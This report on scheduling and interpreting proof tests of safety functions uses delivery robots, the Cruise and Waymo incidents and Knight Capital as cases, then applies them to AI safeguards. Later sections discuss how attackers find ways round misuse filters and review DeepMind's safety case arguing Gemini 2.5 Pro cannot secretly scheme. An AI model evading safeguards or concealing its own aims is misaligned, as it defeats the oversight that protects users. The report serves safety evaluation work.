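A usage counter can mislead the owner of a busy machine as well as a parked one, because almost all of the recorded use may not exercise the safety function. Suppose 160 of the 200 delivery robots run 5,000 hours a year and the other 40 run 500. The fleet then logs 820,000 hours a year, with 20 demands on the remote stop, or one every 41,000 hours. If each stop takes five seconds, the remote stop is in use for a total of 100 seconds a year across the fleet.

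If the stop is tested every 10,000 hours, an average robot goes through nearly four in five of the intervals between tests without a demand on the stop. Scheduling tests by operating hours does no harm by itself, because the tests still happen. But the fleet's 820,000 hours without trouble are not evidence that the stop works, and testing less often because of them is a mistake, since only the 20 demands in that time provide evidence about the stop.

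### How many demands are enough

Suppose the stop fails with the same probability p at every demand, and each demand is independent of the others. It then survives n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent, the owner needs a run of successes so long that a stop with p = 1 per cent would manage it less than 5 per cent of the time:

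0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The owner therefore needs 299 demands without a failure. Statisticians approximate this number with the *rule of three*, n ≈ 3/p. It works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Conversely, after n successes and no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is about 3/n. The figure of 300 demands in the annex to IEC 61508 comes from the same arithmetic.

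| PFD the owner wants to show | Demands without a failure | Years at 20 demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 1.5 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 3 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 15 |
| Below 0.5% | 598 | 30 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 |

Real demands come at random times, so they reveal seized brakes as well as software errors, and the limit applies to the whole probability of failure on demand (PFD). But 15 years is longer than any robot's service life. Two successes are more than would be expected for a software version that is replaced monthly, and even they would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the PFD is below 78 per cent.

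A stop that is well within the target may also fail the demonstration. If its true PFD is 0.5 per cent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 demands without a failure. One failure raises the number of demands needed to 473, which would take nearly 24 years.

### The limits of operating experience

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), applied this reasoning to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aircraft designers aim for catastrophic failures rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also ruled out avoiding this testing by running several separately written programs and multiplying their small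 failure probabilities. The multiplication assumes that the programs fail independently, and checking that assumption would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

Driverless cars face a milder version of the problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do.

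Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for another t without failing is only about one half. The same is true when the record counts demands instead of running time. An owner who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely and then sees 20 successful stops should put the chance that the next 20 all succeed at 21/41, or 51 per cent.

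The robot's target of 1 per cent is far less demanding than an aircraft's, so these results do not rule it out. But they show that an owner who wants to reach it sooner needs other evidence. Bayesian methods can combine that evidence with the record. The assessor states a belief about p before the demands come, then updates it after each success.

Choosing the starting belief is difficult because few engineers could honestly draw a whole probability curve for p. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposes a cautious solution. The assessor commits to one or two statements that the design evidence supports, then does the calculation with the worst curve consistent with them. One such statement is that the program has no faults. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini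 and Povyakalo, 2013) develops this idea.

Suppose the owner gives a probability θ that the stop code is free of faults. In the worst case, all the remaining probability sits on a single value q. After n successes, the chance that the next demand fails is then

(1 − θ)q(1 − q)^n / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

and the owner takes the q that makes this largest. If θ is 10 per cent, about 110 successes bring the chance below 1 per cent. If θ is 50 per cent, 28 are enough, and if it is 90 per cent, four. An owner who treats every value of p as equally likely needs 98. (This is an expected value and a weaker claim than 95 per cent confidence, so none of these numbers should be set directly against the 299.)

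Twenty-eight demands would take the fleet 17 months instead of 15 years. But most of the saving comes from the 50 per cent starting belief, which the demands do little to check. A mathematical proof or an exhaustive test might justify such a figure for a short interlock that stores no data. Nobody could defend it for a learned model, which certainly makes some errors. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) therefore used a weaker kind of prior belief for driverless cars. They found that strong expectations of safety based on the design can reduce the miles needed, provided the expectations are sound. With frequent updates, somebody also has to justify the starting belief again for each version.

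### Code that runs only after an error

Safety functions are rarely exercised partly because much safety code runs only after something else has gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues (2014) studied such code in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly sampled 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, which are programs that store or process data on many computers at once. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most of the system's users.

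In 92 per cent of the 48 catastrophic failures, the system had detected an ordinary, survivable error, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing. Many of the mistakes were trivial. In 25 per cent of the catastrophic failures the handler ignored the error or only logged it, in 8 per cent it shut down far more than it needed to, and in 2 per cent the programmer had left a note to finish the handler later. In another 23 per cent, any test that ran the handler would have exposed the fault. Simple tests could therefore have caught 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. A further 34 per cent involved more complicated error-handling mistakes.

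These programs handled enormous amounts of data every day, but the faulty handlers remained because the errors that called them were rare. More use of the same kind would have been a slow way to find them. Yet 98 per cent of the 198 failures could occur on three computers or fewer, so a tester would not have needed a large installation to reproduce them. The sample consists only of failures, so it can't show how often error handlers work. It does suggest that an auditor should check them first, which for the robot means checking the code that runs when a stop command arrives damaged, late or twice.

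### The Cruise crash

The code that controls how a driverless car responds to a crash also goes unused on most journeys. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. While she was still underneath, it started moving again to pull out of traffic.

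Cruise had designed its cars to reduce further danger after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over after many collisions and stay where it was after others, depending on what it had hit, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. After this crash, it should have stayed where it was.

The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the failure in a technical analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, together with a law firm's investigation. The software located an impact on the car by using the last tracked position of the other party. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, for which the response was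 to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software determined that the car still had to move.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two investigations.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software records a side impact |
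| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | The car comes to a stop and about a twentieth of a second later starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | The software notices that the wheels are turning unequally and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

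The car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped early because of the wheel slip, and the software never determined that a person was underneath.

Routine maintenance could not have revealed this fault. On the morning of the crash, the car had signaled that its right front camera needed recalibration, and technicians cleaned the sensors and confirmed that the calibration was correct. Each part worked as designed, but the function as a whole did the opposite of what was needed. Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction that contributed to the crash.

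The fleet had also not driven far enough to be likely to reveal the fault. After three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The law firm's report describes the crash as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of total driving. Guinness World Records' *Greatest aggregate distance driven by an autonomous vehicle fleet* gives about the same distance for Cruise's driving without a safety driver, reached in early September 2023. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet would have a 5 to 39 per cent chance of meeting the situation at least once in five million miles, and would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95 per cent chance.

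Cruise's clean record before the crash was weak evidence of how rare such an event would be. By the rule of three, five million miles without one rule out only rates higher than about one in 1.7 million miles, which is six times the highest rate in Cruise's estimate. One proof test every 100,000 miles would have meant about 50 tests by then, and all of them would have passed if each had used an upright dummy in clear view of the sensors.

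Cruise's own emergency procedure was another rarely used function. The company had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee said staff abandoned it that night as "too manually intensive". They first rated the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. The remote assistance contractors had seen the car moving within seconds, but a company-wide message saying that it had dragged the woman went out only at 3:45 the next morning. Koopman points out that such plans need regular practice, and that the published investigations do not mention any.

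Koopman's main technical recommendation is that, after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves. The city had criticised Cruise for stranded robotaxis that blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced Cruise's decision to do otherwise. Waiting is safer for anyone who may be under the car, but it makes the car depend on a remote assistant being available.

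### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

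Waymo (2026) told the utilities commission that traffic signals began to fail at about noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, appears to have counted these stops as cars when it reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In at least 63 cases, people had to fetch the car. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo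 cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of these incidents delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Each request was routine, and a remote employee could have dealt with any one of them quickly. What the system had not met before was so many of them at once. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time for its entire fleet. The cars that passed through the blackout area alone came to nearly 12 for each of them. (CBS News also says that the cars lost their mobile connection. Waymo's filing blames the backlog. In either case the car would have been left waiting for an answer.)

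The delivery robots could fail in the same way. Suppose a robot requests permission to cross a road when the lights are out, and an operator needs one minute to look and reply. On a normal day the fleet might send ten requests an hour, which two operators can easily handle. If a power cut makes all 200 robots send requests within a few minutes, the last one waits an hour and 40 minutes. Testing each robot separately would never reveal this delay. Spreading the tests through the year finds a bug in a shared update sooner, but it makes it even less likely that two robots will send requests at the same time.

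A fault like this can also develop without any change to the software. Two operators may be enough for 50 robots but too few for 200. Waymo said it was refining its checks to match the current size of its fleet. For a function that relies on people, the auditor should therefore record how many simultaneous demands the staff have handled successfully and compare that number with the size of the fleet.

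The backup suffered from the same overload. Police and firefighters can call a Waymo hotline for help moving a stuck car. City dispatchers made 31 calls to it during the power cut, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. On an ordinary day, the cars' requests and the firefighters' calls would have looked like separate channels.

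Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. According to SFCTA, the company also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. These measures address the cause directly. However, Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car or when it would have more capacity, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the system could now handle.

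Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the US government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the same article, Koopman said that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, damage the mobile network and block roads at once, a combination that ordinary driving would not test, however many miles the cars covered.

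### One software version in every unit

A large fleet quickly accumulates demands on a safety function, but its owner may overestimate how much independent evidence hundreds of clean records provide. The hardware records are partly independent because each robot has its own brake, but all 200 robots run the same software. If a bug appears only when a robot switches between mobile masts, a hundred successful stops with a steady signal are no evidence against it, whether they came from one robot or from a hundred.

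Cruise recalled 950 units and reported that all of them had the defect. The car in the crash had about 5,100 miles on its odometer. Driving it ten times as far would not have removed the fault.

The shared version has one statistical advantage: the owner can add together all 20 demands a year because they test the same code. But they count as 20 independent trials only if the situations differ. Suppose the owner collects 300 successful stops, ten at each of 30 places, and the outcomes at any one place have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the total by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 stops then count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the PFD is about 5.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

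Frequent releases further divide the evidence among software versions. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April for an earlier defect, lists affected versions with the dates 12 January and 9 February in their names, four weeks apart. If the company had released a version every four weeks for two years, its five million miles would have averaged about 190,000 miles per version.

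A shared fault also changes the timing of failures. At a PFD of 1 per cent, independent faults cause failed stops one at a time and years apart, so the owner has time to learn from each. A shared fault can go unnoticed for years and then cause failures in many units on the same day, when all of them meet the condition that triggers it. The cars can also block one another, as some robotaxis did in the December power cut, according to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Freeing one car could mean first moving another, which is hard to arrange if the remote system treats each car separately.

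### What field data finds

Despite these limits, ordinary use reveals conditions that no test designer thought of. Before the crash, few people would have planned a test in which another car throws a pedestrian under the robotaxi's bumper, the pedestrian has one leg raised, and the lane beside them is wrongly mapped. Koopman reports that Cruise staff afterwards used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a crash. One real case was enough to add this scenario to the list of tests. Cruise then used its old driving data to help estimate how often the scenario might recur, and within a month it had a software update that would have kept the car still.

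One collision in service exposed a fault in Cruise's software, which could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* states that an update on 25 March 2023 corrected the fault on all affected cars. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo recalled its software in 2026 after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio. Because the cars in a fleet share software, they also share its faults, but a fault exposed by one car's accident can be corrected on all of them.

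Field data also shows how common each dangerous condition is. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a method that concentrates simulated tests where failures seem likely, then weights each result by how often that situation arises in real operation. Suppose 40 of 1,000 simulated stops fail on wet slopes at the edge of network coverage. If 5 per cent of real demands happen in such places, these failures add 0.2 percentage points to the PFD. If 25 per cent do, they add a full point, which is the owner's entire target. The tester can estimate the 4 per cent failure rate in an afternoon of simulation, but only road records can show what share of real demands happen in such places. DNV notes that the result depends on a sufficiently realistic simulator and an accurate description of normal operation.

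Somebody may already have been hurt before these lessons are learned, and the lessons tend to fit the last event better than the next. Waymo's new measures after the power cut dealt mainly with dark traffic signals. On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks display in San Francisco and road closures, rather than dark signals, trapped Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of battery power. SlashGear counts around a dozen affected cars, while ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that at one corner a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled one when they could have driven round it.

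That evening may also have exposed a fault in a function meant for such occasions. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor, Daniel Lurie, cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". The letter is second-hand evidence, and Waymo's statement in the article does not address the overrides. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by the end of 2025, but very few of those miles can have involved a firefighter trying to move a car.

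## Retesting after changes to the model, the software or the surroundings

Many latent faults in AI systems begin on the day somebody changes something, unlike rust, which takes years to seize a robot's brake. A faulty update can disable the remote stop on all 200 robots overnight. At Anthropic, one misapplied flag switched off the filters on the contractor platforms. The change can also happen outside the system, as when a mobile operator retires an old network standard.

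Changes to learned models are especially likely to affect safety functions because engineers can't confine a change to one part of the model. A programmer who edits the robot's delivery messages can usually show that the stop routine never uses that code. But a language model has no separate routine for refusing, and *fine-tuning* (further training on a small set of examples) adjusts the same numbers that produce its refusals. A model trained to write livelier advertisements may therefore also answer dangerous questions differently.

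Suppose the robots get an update every month, and one update in a hundred breaks the stop on all of them. Suppose also that a test stop reveals 90 per cent of such faults, and that the owner withdraws the update after the first failed stop.

| Test schedule | Failed stops a year from faulty updates |
|---|---|
| All robots in the same week each year | 0.11 |
| One robot about every other day | 0.017 |
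| One robot before each release | 0.012 |

Testing before each release takes only 12 extra stops a year. Spreading the yearly tests out works nearly as well. A firm with a single trading system can't spread its tests over a fleet, so it depends much more on the test before release. The remaining 0.012 comes from faults that the test can't reveal, and only a better test would reduce it.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

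On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the fault to Power Peg, a feature of the program that took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled them (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Power Peg used a counter to stop sending once an order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. Power Peg would no longer stop after this change, but nobody tested it.

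The fault stayed hidden for seven years. Scheduling tests by usage would never have led to one, because the code didn't run, but a test triggered by the 2005 change could have found the fault at once.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

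Knight had a warning before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which left the old Power Peg code active on those servers too. An owner who plans to undo a bad update by restoring the previous version should test that step too, since it is another change.

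The error continued because several controls were missing. The program did not compare the orders it sent with those it had received, and Knight had no procedure for halting it when it malfunctioned. The account holding the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped new orders when the account passed it. Staff watched a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, so an auditor who asked only whether the firm had a kill switch could have been told truthfully that it did.

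When Knight reviewed its controls the year before, its staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its market access rule.

### From a change to a test

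To avoid Knight's mistake, the owner first writes down what each safety function depends on. For the remote stop, this includes the camera, the command format, the mobile network, the signing certificate and the number of operators on duty. The list should also include dormant code and any part that two functions share. For Power Peg, Knight's engineers would have needed to list the counter it used and the flag that switched it on.

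The owner then decides which tests each type of change triggers.

| Change | What it can break | Test it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Refusals and obedience to a stop command | All safety tests, before release |
| Fine-tune | Refusals on subjects outside the new training examples | The same requests to the old and new versions, on every subject |
| Edited prompt | Instructions about when to stop or ask | A stop command early and late in a long session |
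| Changed classifier threshold | The share of harmful requests that it blocks | A fresh run of harmful and harmless examples |
| Robot software update | Command format or brake control | A full stop on one robot before release, then a version check on all 200 |
| Replaced camera | Alignment and the operator's view | The marked-board check, then a stop ordered from the picture |
| New tool or supplier interface | The stop's reach, if work can continue through the new route | A stop while the new tool is running |
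| Larger fleet or new route | Operators' capacity or braking distance | Many requests at once, and a loaded stop on the steepest slope |
| Return to an earlier version | Anything that has come to depend on the newer one | The tests for a new version |

Running the full set of tests after every small edit is unworkable if, for example, the tests take two days and staff edit the prompt every morning. A practical compromise is to run a short automated test after every change, and the full set when the change affects something on the dependency list. Small losses can still add up between full tests. If ten edits each lower a classifier's detection rate by 0.3 percentage points, no single comparison may look alarming, but the total loss is three points. The tester should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that passed the full set.

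After the release, somebody has to confirm that the change reached every unit. If an update misses one robot in a fleet of 200, a random check of 20 has only a 10 per cent chance of including it. A nightly comparison of the version numbers reported by all 200 would find it by the next morning. It would also have found Knight's eighth server, provided it used the version installed on the server and not the technician's record of the installation.

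A test can leave the system changed. In October 2011 Knight Capital ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday one trading desk was still quoting prices based on the test data. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The final check after a test therefore has to cover the data as well as the settings.

The person who schedules the tests will not hear about every change. A supplier may alter a hosted model without changing its name, or an engineer may edit a setting during an emergency and forget to record it. A calendar limit on the time between tests covers these cases. Suppose unreported changes switch off the misuse filter on a platform once every two years on average, and each test finds the fault. By the formula λT/2, the filter is off for about 6 per cent of the time with quarterly tests, 2 per cent with monthly tests and 0.07 per cent with daily ones. Daily tests are feasible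 here because a program can send a few requests that the filter should always block and raise an alarm if one gets through. Each test of the robot's brake takes a person and a free stretch of ground, so the limit there has to be the existing calendar interval.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

A model's abilities and its safety behaviour can change separately, so they need separate tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers new frontier models and any major change in how OpenAI deploys an existing one. It has looser requirements for models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils (trains a smaller model to imitate) or quantises (stores with less precise numbers). If the original model was below the "High" capability threshold, the new one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities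 have grown significantly.

That rule is reasonable for deciding whether a model has become more dangerous, but neither it nor the capability tests show whether the refusals still work. OpenAI runs those tests on a version that almost never refuses, in order to measure everything the model can do. An auditor therefore also needs results from the version that users receive, with its prompt and filters in place.

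The best way to compare two versions is to send both the same requests. Suppose the old version refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new one refuses 960. The strength of the evidence for a real difference depends on how many individual answers changed. If the new version lost ten refusals and gained none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because if losses and gains were equally likely, all ten changes would be losses only once in 1,024 times. If it lost 30 and gained 20, chance is a more plausible explanation, because at least 30 of the 50 changes would be losses about one time in ten.

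The second result may still be more worrying. The update changed 50 answers, and if the 30 lost refusals all concern one subject, the model may have a serious gap that the total doesn't show. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, the tester should run the old version twice to learn how many answers change without an update. The tester should also set a limit for each subject before seeing the results.

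### Safeguards that age without a change

Safeguards against misuse can weaken even when the system itself does not change, because attackers keep looking for a way round them. Suppose a *red team*, a group that attacks a safeguard to test it, estimates that finding a way round takes 2,000 hours of skilled work on average. If 100 people each spend five hours a week trying, one of them should succeed in about four weeks. If 1,000 people try, it should take less than three days. The safeguard would then last a tenth as long, even if the red team's estimate were still correct.

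Once somebody finds a method, others can copy it, so the failures that follow are not independent. The formula λT/2 can describe how often new methods appear, but not how many people will use each one. Suppose a new method appears once a month on average, and every reassessment finds and closes all the open ones. With quarterly reassessments, at least one method is open 68 per cent of the time. With weekly ones the figure is 11 per cent, and with daily ones about 2 per cent. (These are not probabilities that an attack succeeds, since other safeguards may stop the attacker, who may also lack the skill or materials to go further.)

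*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes planning for reassessment part of the original approval. The institute recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then describe the safeguards and gather evidence that they work. The description should include "maintenance safeguards", which are meant to keep the others effective over time. The developer then plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, so good test results without a plan for repeating them would not justify a release. The institute also recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence.

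The summary of these principles sets no standard interval, and a single interval is unlikely to suit every safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example safety case that relies on a continuous signal instead. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer has red teams estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to combine these estimates with information about the AI model's abilities and the likely attackers, and calculate how much the safeguards reduce real misuse. After release, the developer keeps the estimate current through continuous testing or by rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. If the calculated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer strengthens the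 safeguards or changes the deployment.

This approach ties the developer's next action to the measured risk rather than to a date, but its result is only as accurate as the effort estimates. The institute suggests testing different safeguards separately and combining the results, because testing them all at once is often impractical. If one method of evasion works against two safeguards, treating them as independent will overstate the protection, as it would for two robot radios on the same mobile network.

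Automation makes frequent reassessment more practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal method that finds weaknesses in the company's filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic compared an automated system with the rewards it offered between April and September 2026 for weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers, and recorded the goal as complete in October. A company can run an automated system after every classifier update, while a reward programme may need months to attract enough attempts.

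Repairs are changes too, so they also call for retesting. When a classifier is retrained to block a new method, the tester should recheck the older methods and a sample of harmless requests. The retraining may have reopened a weakness that an earlier repair closed, or it may block so many ordinary users that somebody lowers the threshold.

### How AI companies schedule re-evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine scheduled dates with event-based triggers. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which operates alongside its *Preparedness Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations.

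| Policy | Calendar rule | Triggers between dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy | A risk report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, governance framework | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | A material change in abilities, a riskier use or integration, or a serious incident |
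| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Periodic deeper tests, without a stated interval | A new frontier model, a significant change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain from a small update |

Google DeepMind also commits to repeated evaluation. *The Frontier Safety Framework*, whose latest listed version is 3.1 (April 2026), calls for protocols that detect dangerous levels of capability throughout a model's life cycle. In version 2.0, the company said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly" and to set alert thresholds that would give early warning.

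Anthropic's earlier rule, which called for new evaluations after a fourfold increase in computing power or after six months, was closer to a usage-based interval with a calendar limit. Computing power is easy to count, while deciding whether a model is "significantly more capable" takes judgment. But computing power has become a poorer guide to ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, so a model could gain a dangerous ability well before its developer had used four times the computing power.

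Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it once completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The robot calculations give some support to this change, because raising test coverage from 70 to 95 per cent helped far more than testing four times as often. The argument for a longer interval holds only if the extra time goes into better tests, and it is weaker for a model whose abilities are growing quickly.

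These schedules mainly govern reports and capability evaluations, so an auditor should not treat them as a proof-test schedule. Anthropic's February 2026 report appeared on time while the filters on the contractor platforms were off. The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August, the latest month the interval allowed. If a safeguard changes between reports, the policy generally lets the company disclose the change in the next report.

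OpenAI's six-monthly decision has a similar weakness. The company doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, but a misuse safeguard can become less effective while those abilities stay the same. OpenAI also promises an update when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, and a review of safeguards if evidence suggests that they are failing. Both promises depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a latent fault gives no sign, so regular tests have to supply the evidence.

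A safety function may also need retesting when a model moves to a new setting, even if the model is unchanged. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for research, internal use and public release. A stop that works in a sealed research environment may not work once the model can reach outside systems.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The article puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. Continuous checks therefore compete with other uses of the same chips, so an auditor should ask whether anyone can switch them off to save money.

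### How long a safety case stays valid

A safety case describes a system at one moment, so whoever writes it needs to state when it expires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this question for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. That would require both great skill at concealment and an understanding of its own situation, and tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

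The reviewers looked for the period over which this conclusion was supposed to hold. In the model card published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind makes a related assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the models DeepMind develops before the next regular testing interval will stay below the corresponding danger level too. The threshold provides some margin for growth between tests.

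Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind is actively trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. For example, an assistant is more useful if it understands its situation. A case based on what a model cannot do may therefore expire sooner if its developer succeeds in improving the model. The reviewers do not show that any Gemini model crossed a danger level between tests. They recommend that developers justify how long the case remains valid and say which observed behaviour would end that period.

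They also use Knight Capital as a counterexample to one step in DeepMind's argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. At Knight, one faulty software installation did enormous damage although nobody hid anything. A safety case that relies on a model's lack of stealth may therefore not cover an honest mistake in an update.

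OpenAI's governance framework partly meets the reviewers' demands. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. That would require fresh evidence during training, before a changed model reaches users.

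Reviews have to keep pace with the changes as well. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the DeepMind review. If the delivery robots received a new software version every month, the fleet would be three versions past the one under review by the time a review that long ended. The owner could ask the reviewers to approve the dependency list, the change-to-test map and the conditions for expiry, and then have a smaller team check each release against these.

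For the remote stop, the safety case might expire after twelve months, or earlier if a change goes out without its test, the fleet grows beyond 200 robots, or a stop fails and nobody can explain why. The owner also has to decide in advance what the robots may do after it expires. They might keep to routes away from busy roads until the missing tests are complete. Without such a rule, operators would probably keep the whole fleet running until someone found time to test the stop.

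## Checking the schedule against laws and standards

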